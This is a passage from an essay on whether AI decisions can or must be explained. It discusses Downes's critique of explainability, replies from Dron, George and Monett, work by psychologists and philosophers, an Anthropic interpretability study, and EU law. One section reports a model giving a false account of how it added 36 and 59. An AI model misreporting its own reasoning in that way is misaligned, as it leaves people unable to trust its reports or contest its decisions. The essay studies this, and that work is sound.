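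In October he described as great a paper by Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz on whether language models understand. Downes (2026), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, summarised its claim that the models can grasp concepts, facts about the world and underlying principles, but through many mechanisms running in parallel, without the human preference for a single overriding principle. An accurate explanation of an output might therefore be a long list of mechanisms, which few people would find satisfying. According to the paper, the models also have internal representations that function like human concepts. Downes had denied in 2017 that the patterns in neural networks contain representations at all, but he did not remark on the difference.

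The clearest link is in *I would rather be judged by a robot*, a November comment on an article in favour of robot judges. Downes (2026) accepted that humans are far more biased than AI, but said that human judgement has a nuance the article misses. A million variables lie behind people's decisions, he wrote, and humans pick up on them without always being able to say what they are or cite them as reasons. He attributed this ability to the brain's 86 billion neurons and their connections. So he thinks a network can respond to more than anyone can state as a reason. But he was talking about human judges, and he called AI systems "still toys in comparison". He did not say that the same ability excuses an AI system from explaining itself.

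### The replies in the journal

The article appears with two replies in Vol. 3 No. 1 (2026) of the *Journal of Open, Distance, and Digital Education*. The first reply grew out of a peer review by Jon Dron, who had argued with Downes about connectivism years before. Dron asked for changes to the draft. Downes declined most of them, saying they would require a new paper, and the editors suggested that Dron write a riposte instead. He wrote it with Stella George, a colleague at Athabasca University.

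Dron and George (2026), in *A matter of principle*, say that Downes mistakes principles for laws. They think a principle is a starting point for discussion, and can be useful without being universal or settling every case. They concede that nobody can currently explain large language models "with any precision", but point out that plenty of other AI systems are explicable. They also reject the assumption that a system must be explainable to everyone. People who buy sausages rely on food inspection agencies instead of checking the meat under a microscope, and Dron and George think it is likewise enough if experts can explain what an AI system does.

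This is a good answer to Downes's complaint about the public's ignorance, but it doesn't help with large language models if experts can't explain those precisely either. And food inspectors mostly test for toxins and bacteria, which is closer to testing an AI system's outputs than to explaining them. Downes seems comfortable with testing. Jisc, a British education technology body, stated that people can count as understanding a model if they have tested and monitored it enough to trust how it behaves, even when they can't follow what happens inside it. Downes (2026) described this statement as "common-sense" in *The ethical application of AI in learning analytics*.

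Dron and George agree with Downes that explainability is not itself a moral principle, but they see it as a means of following a more basic one, doing no harm. If the makers of a technology can't know whether it will cause harm, and there is a good chance that it will, supplying it is morally problematic. Dron and George compare the warnings that come with generative AI to those of a drug dealer who admits to not fully knowing what is in the product: "better than nothing, but not enough". On this view explainability still matters morally, and Downes's engine and sausage examples don't refute that. How much it matters depends on whether testing could prevent the same harms. Dron and George say that generative AI would stay unpredictable even if people could audit its "thinking", because it can combine words, code and other tools in endless new ways. If so, explanations would be more useful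 for finding out what went wrong than for preventing it.

In the second reply, *On machine unintelligence and ethical principles*, Dagmar Monett (2026) of the Berlin School of Economics and Law says that Downes has the aim of explainability wrong. She says people need to know which factors led to a decision, such as their gender, social group or place of residence, so that they can contest it if it discriminates against them. They don't need to follow billions of bits or know the weight of each connection. She calls the problem, as Downes poses it, "overcomplicated and exaggerated unnecessarily".

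This is the better of the two replies on explainability, because it removes most of the difficulties Downes raises. A list of factors can be short even if the calculation is long. Such a list also avoids his quandary, since "your postcode lowered your score" attributes no beliefs or motives to the machine. Researchers would still have to show that they can reliably identify the factors in a large network, and Monett doesn't show this. She doubts counterfactuals as a method, calling them an open research field with almost no practical applications.

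Monett also objects to likening machines to people. Downes defined AI as digital tools that can perform functions such as reviewing, summarising, translating and composing. Monett replies that current AI has none of these capabilities. She says that human reviewers don't review texts by multiplying matrices, and that people name programs after what they hope the programs do.

This is wrong as a description of what AI systems can do in 2026. They routinely summarise and translate documents, and do much harder things. In *From the First Artificial Neuron to the Riemann Hypothesis*, Downes (2026) recommended in November an article that follows the history of AI up to this year's announcement that AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Monett herself writes later in the reply that machine translation remains far behind the nuance of human translators, which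 presupposes that machines translate. Her claim that machines don't do these things as humans do is more defensible, but a different method can still produce a summary.

Downes also disagrees with her on the deeper question, writing in *What Does the 'I' in AI Really Mean?* (2026) that human and machine intelligence are "fundamentally the same", with limited differences due to their physical composition. But he shares some of her caution about language. In the 2025 post, he objected to people who say that a computer "reads" or "copies" its training data, "when it does no such thing".

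Downes responded to both replies in his newsletter in May 2026. He said his target was Floridi's suggestion of a global consensus, and the policies, guidelines and even laws that entrench such principles. He wrote that some of these principles, like explainability and accountability, "aren't even ethical principles at all", though a year earlier he had called it only "arguable" that explaining an AI has nothing to do with its morality. He read Dron and George as essentially agreeing that principles are not universal, and he quoted Monett's criticism of his definition of AI without answering it. He did not mention the food inspectors, or Monett's point that people want to know the factors behind a decision and not the weights.

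## Does it follow that AI decisions cannot be usefully explained?

Even if Downes is right that a neural network stores nothing like a rule, the conclusion that nobody should demand explanations of AI decisions requires two more premises. The first is that a useful explanation has to state a rule the system followed. The second is that when a system can't meet the demand for an explanation, people should drop the demand and keep the system. Downes never sets out the argument in this form, and most of the authors whose work bears on it don't mention him, so how their findings apply to his view has to be inferred.

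### The comparison with people

Human brains are neural networks too, and people still give reasons for what they do. Whether this supports the case for explainable AI depends on how well those reasons explain their actions.

The philosopher Elanor Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that automated systems may be unable to give people much of what they want from an explanation. People want to check that a decision was fair, find out what they can do about it, and see whether the system harms society. For this they need to know the difference-makers, the factors without which the decision would have gone the other way. Sometimes any difference-maker is enough. If an applicant learns that a bank refused her a mortgage because she has no long-term loan history, she knows what to work on. But to judge whether the refusal was fair, she also needs to know why loan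 history counts. It might be a sign of responsible borrowing, or it might only go along with being well off.

Taylor thinks this further question asks for a reason, meaning a decision-maker's own motive and justification. Asking a machine for one treats it as a rational being, which she finds as misguided as asking a cloud why it rained on her. She recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes, for instance by whether they consistently favour the rich. She admits it is unclear how well this would serve all the purposes people had in mind for explanations.

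But her mortgage question can be answered without appealing to motives. A statistician could check whether loan history still predicts repayment among applicants who are equally wealthy. If it doesn't, the bank is in effect penalising people for being poor. The bank's managers could also state their reasons for using the system. Taylor points out that companies often keep such reasons to themselves, but a law could change that.

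In a short item about the paper, Downes agreed that AIs don't work like rational beings and added in parentheses, without elaborating, that humans don't either. The aside fits his view that people act on recognition, but it weakens Taylor's argument more than it supports it, because she relies on a contrast between people and machines. People ask judges and employers for reasons, and often find the answers useful. If judges and employers don't decide by consulting reasons, then a reason can be useful without describing how the decision was made.

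Psychologists have evidence for a version of the aside. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked directly whether it could have had an effect, almost everyone denied it.

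In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to influence their answers in a later task. For example, "ocean-moon" was meant to prompt the answer "Tide" when students were asked to name a detergent. On average, such pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never cited them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

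Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 article perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, but knew of no research programme continuing its work. The article does not show that people are always wrong about themselves, because Nisbett and Wilson picked situations where they expected errors. Someone who has to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings has no good reason to report. A philosophical article, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that sceptics about introspection have misread the stocking study because they misidentify what introspection is about.

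The researchers detected the effect of position by comparing choices across positions, without needing any insight from the people who chose. They tentatively suggested that shoppers are used to looking around before they decide and so may pass over whatever they see first. Researchers can study an AI system from outside in the same way, by varying its inputs.

### Doctors and their surroundings

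In *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, the medical ethicist Jonathan Adams (2023) uses outside explanations to distinguish people from machines. He defends the principle of "explicability" proposed by Floridi and his colleagues, which Downes rejects. Adams accepts that explicability serves other principles, such as avoiding harm, but thinks it can still be a principle in its own right, at a middle level between general moral theory and particular decisions.

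Adams then considers an objection. Doctors often decide by intuition and can't say how, so the principle seems either to rule out much of ordinary medicine or to set a double standard for machines. He replies that doctors absorb social norms as they gain expertise. An outsider who studies those norms can often find the reason for a decision when the doctor can't articulate it. He sees no reason to prefer the decision-maker's own explanation to one that somebody else finds. He says AI systems have no such reliable link to norms that people have reflected on and accepted.

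The reply succeeds against the view that only the decision-maker can explain a decision. It does less well at separating doctors from machines, as an example from Adams's own paper shows. He imagines a hospital that uses a program to predict which pneumonia patients will die, so that it can admit those at highest risk. The program has learned from its training data that asthma lowers the risk. It made this dangerous error because the asthmatic patients in the data had gone to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them. So people can explain this program's error by its surroundings too, in this case the hospital that produced the data.

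Adams answers that anyone who knows about lungs would notice the mistake about asthma, but the program might contain any number of others that nobody would notice. That is a fair worry and a reason to look inside the network, since knowing where the data came from does not remove it.

### Looking inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to identify the internal features and computations by which a network produces its outputs. One of the most detailed studies is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic examined its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024.

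A single neuron in such a model typically has several unrelated functions. Researchers think this is partly because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, which fits Downes's description of knowledge as distributed. The team therefore trained a second network to imitate much of the first, using 30 million "features" of which only a few are active at a time. Many features correspond to something a person can name, and the researchers labelled them by reading the text that activated them. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced which others and drew a simplified graph of the main steps. They tested the graph by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

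In one test, the model had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

They also gave the model a short medical case about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe abdominal pain, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. When asked to suggest one further symptom to ask about, the model chose visual disturbances. The graph contained features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although the word did not appear in the prompt. The pregnancy contributed most to activating these features, followed by the blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed them, the model instead suggested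 asking about decreased appetite, a sign of gallbladder and bile duct problems, which it had also represented as a possibility.

The pre-eclampsia graph is close to the list of factors that Monett wants people to have. It also weakens Downes's best reason for thinking knowledge can't be put into words, which is the shortage of features that people can name. Researchers can now find some of these features in a trained network. A feature can have a recognisable function and still contribute to many kinds of knowledge. For example, one feature is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and it was also active when the model dated a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, since 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

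The study's limits support Downes's view. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successes cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The imitation network does not match the model exactly, and the graphs represent the differences as "error" terms that nobody can interpret. The graphs also leave out how the model selects which earlier words to attend to. In a less clear-cut medical case, the team could not tell whether the model was weighing two heart conditions against each other or merely responding to words associated with both. Anthropic writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a post about the research, that the developers don't understand how models do most of what they do. Far more capable models have appeared since, and the method may not work as well on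 them.

### A false account of addition

The team also asked the model to add 36 and 59. Its method differed from the one children learn at school. One group of features estimated the sum at about 92, while another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these gave 95.

When a researcher asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The graph for the original answer did not show this procedure. The team's explanation is that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and that training separately gave it a different way to add.

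The model's account resembles the students' remarks about Tide. Both accounts are plausible, but each describes what usually explains such an answer, not what produced this one. The model's account is better in one way, because it justifies the answer. Carrying the 1 is a valid method, so anyone who follows the steps can confirm that 95 is correct.

A justification is enough for a sum, but someone who has been refused a loan needs to know what the system responded to, because a respectable reason that played no part in the decision could hide one that did, such as her sex. A bank therefore can't meet a demand for an explanation just by having a language model write one. The addition example is also evidence against the premise that useful explanations must state a single rule, because most people can follow "It estimated the size and worked out the last digit separately", which describes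 two partial methods running side by side.

### What European law requires

The EU's highest court has ruled on what a person can ask for after an automated decision. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as too poor. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, she was entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The Vienna court that handled the dispute saw clear signs that the information she received was false, since it showed her credit as very good.

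The Court of Justice of the European Union summarises its judgment in this case, C-203/22, in the press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Just sending her an algorithm is not enough, because that would be neither concise nor intelligible. It could be appropriate to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. A trade secret doesn't automatically exempt the company. It must show the protected information to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

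The change-in-data explanation the Court suggests is a counterfactual, the kind of explanation Downes thought most promising. It requires no account of the network's inner workings, although "procedure and principles" may sound like the rule-like account that Downes thinks unavailable.

The requirement set by the word "actually" is harder to meet. It rules out invented accounts such as the one about carrying the 1. A single counterfactual may also fall short, because it doesn't show the customer how the company used the rest of her data. For a simple scoring formula, the company can just list the factors and their effects. For a large network, it would need evidence that its list is accurate. The press release includes no exception for systems too complicated to describe.

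Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, adds a right against organisations that use AI systems, whether or not they built them. It covers decisions based on the output of certain systems that the Act classes as high-risk, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person and she believes it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

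An employer might meet this by telling a rejected applicant that a program ranked 200 applications, that a manager read the top 20, and that hers ranked low mainly because she had no driving licence. The first two statements describe what the employer did and require no knowledge of the network. The third requires the employer to know what drove the ranking, though not the value of every weight. The less the manager contributes to the decision, the more the explanation depends on the third statement. If the manager just accepts the program's choice, almost everything the applicant wants to know is about the program.

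It is not entirely clear when this right takes effect. The amended EU AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and Article 113, *Entry into Force and Application*, does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. But the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law published in July 2026, delayed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. These rules will apply to areas such as employment and education from 2 December 2027, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so it is doubtful how much use anyone can make of it before then.

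### Two responses to opaque networks

In the 2019 blog post *Six kinds of explanation for AI (one is useless)*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that accountability has never required anyone to know what each weight means. Auditors can examine a bank's accounts without mapping its employees' synapses. Bryson thinks every company that sells AI should likewise keep records of how people built, tested and released it, since the law can hold only people accountable. Most commercial systems should also let outsiders vary the inputs and see what changes the output, or keep logs of inputs and decisions. She would let companies choose whether to make the inner workings readable, as long as they are liable for what their systems do.

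Bryson also compares people with networks, but her conclusion differs from the one in Downes's aside. She writes that people often don't know why they act, and learn to guess from experience and from what others have taught them. Engineers can do something similar for a network by fitting a simpler, readable model to it. She regards such models as useful, even though they are not the mechanism itself.

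Her bank analogy is good, but an auditor can use accounts to check whether the bank followed its own procedures, while a refused applicant wants to know about her own case. To explain individual decisions, Bryson relies on varying the inputs, which finds only the factors that somebody thinks to vary. In Adams's hospital, a tester who changed only the patient's age would have missed the problem with asthma. Liability helps by giving companies a motive to search more widely, but it applies only after someone has been harmed and has managed to show it.

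Walid Saba, an AI researcher who favours symbolic methods, argued in a blog article for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that nobody will ever be able to explain what a neural network does. He agrees with Downes that a network's representations are distributed and subsymbolic, but he sees this as a flaw. In his view, explaining a decision means retracing the steps that led to it. A symbolic program can do this because it keeps a record of how it combined the parts. A neuron passes on only a total, which could have come from infinitely many different sums. A total of 0.87, for example, could be 0.5 × 1 + 0.37 × 1 or 0.2 × 3 + 0.27 × 1.

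The argument fails as it stands. Nobody has to work backwards from 0.87, because the weights of a trained network are known and an engineer can record every input as the network runs. Addition isn't reversible either, since 5 could be 2 + 3 or 1 + 4, but we can still explain how a pocket calculator works. Saba makes a stronger point when he says that numbers can't be used to explain anything until someone knows what they stand for. The features that Lindsey and colleagues labelled supply some of that meaning for some prompts.

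Saba also dislikes counterfactuals. He cites work comparing them to adversarial examples, which are tiny changes, often invisible to a person, that make a network misclassify an image with high confidence. If changing a few pixels would switch the label from "building" to "car", a person learns very little from the change. This is less of a problem for a loan application, where the inputs are things like income and missed payments.

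Saba and Downes thus share a premise about how networks store knowledge, but Saba treats the lack of explanations as a defect in the networks, while Downes treats it as a reason to doubt the demand for explanations. The premise doesn't settle which of them is right, because that also depends on what people would lose by giving up the network or the explanation. A patient might reasonably prefer an opaque program that diagnoses her illness more accurately than any readable one, but a defendant held in jail before trial because of a program's decision needs grounds he can contest now.
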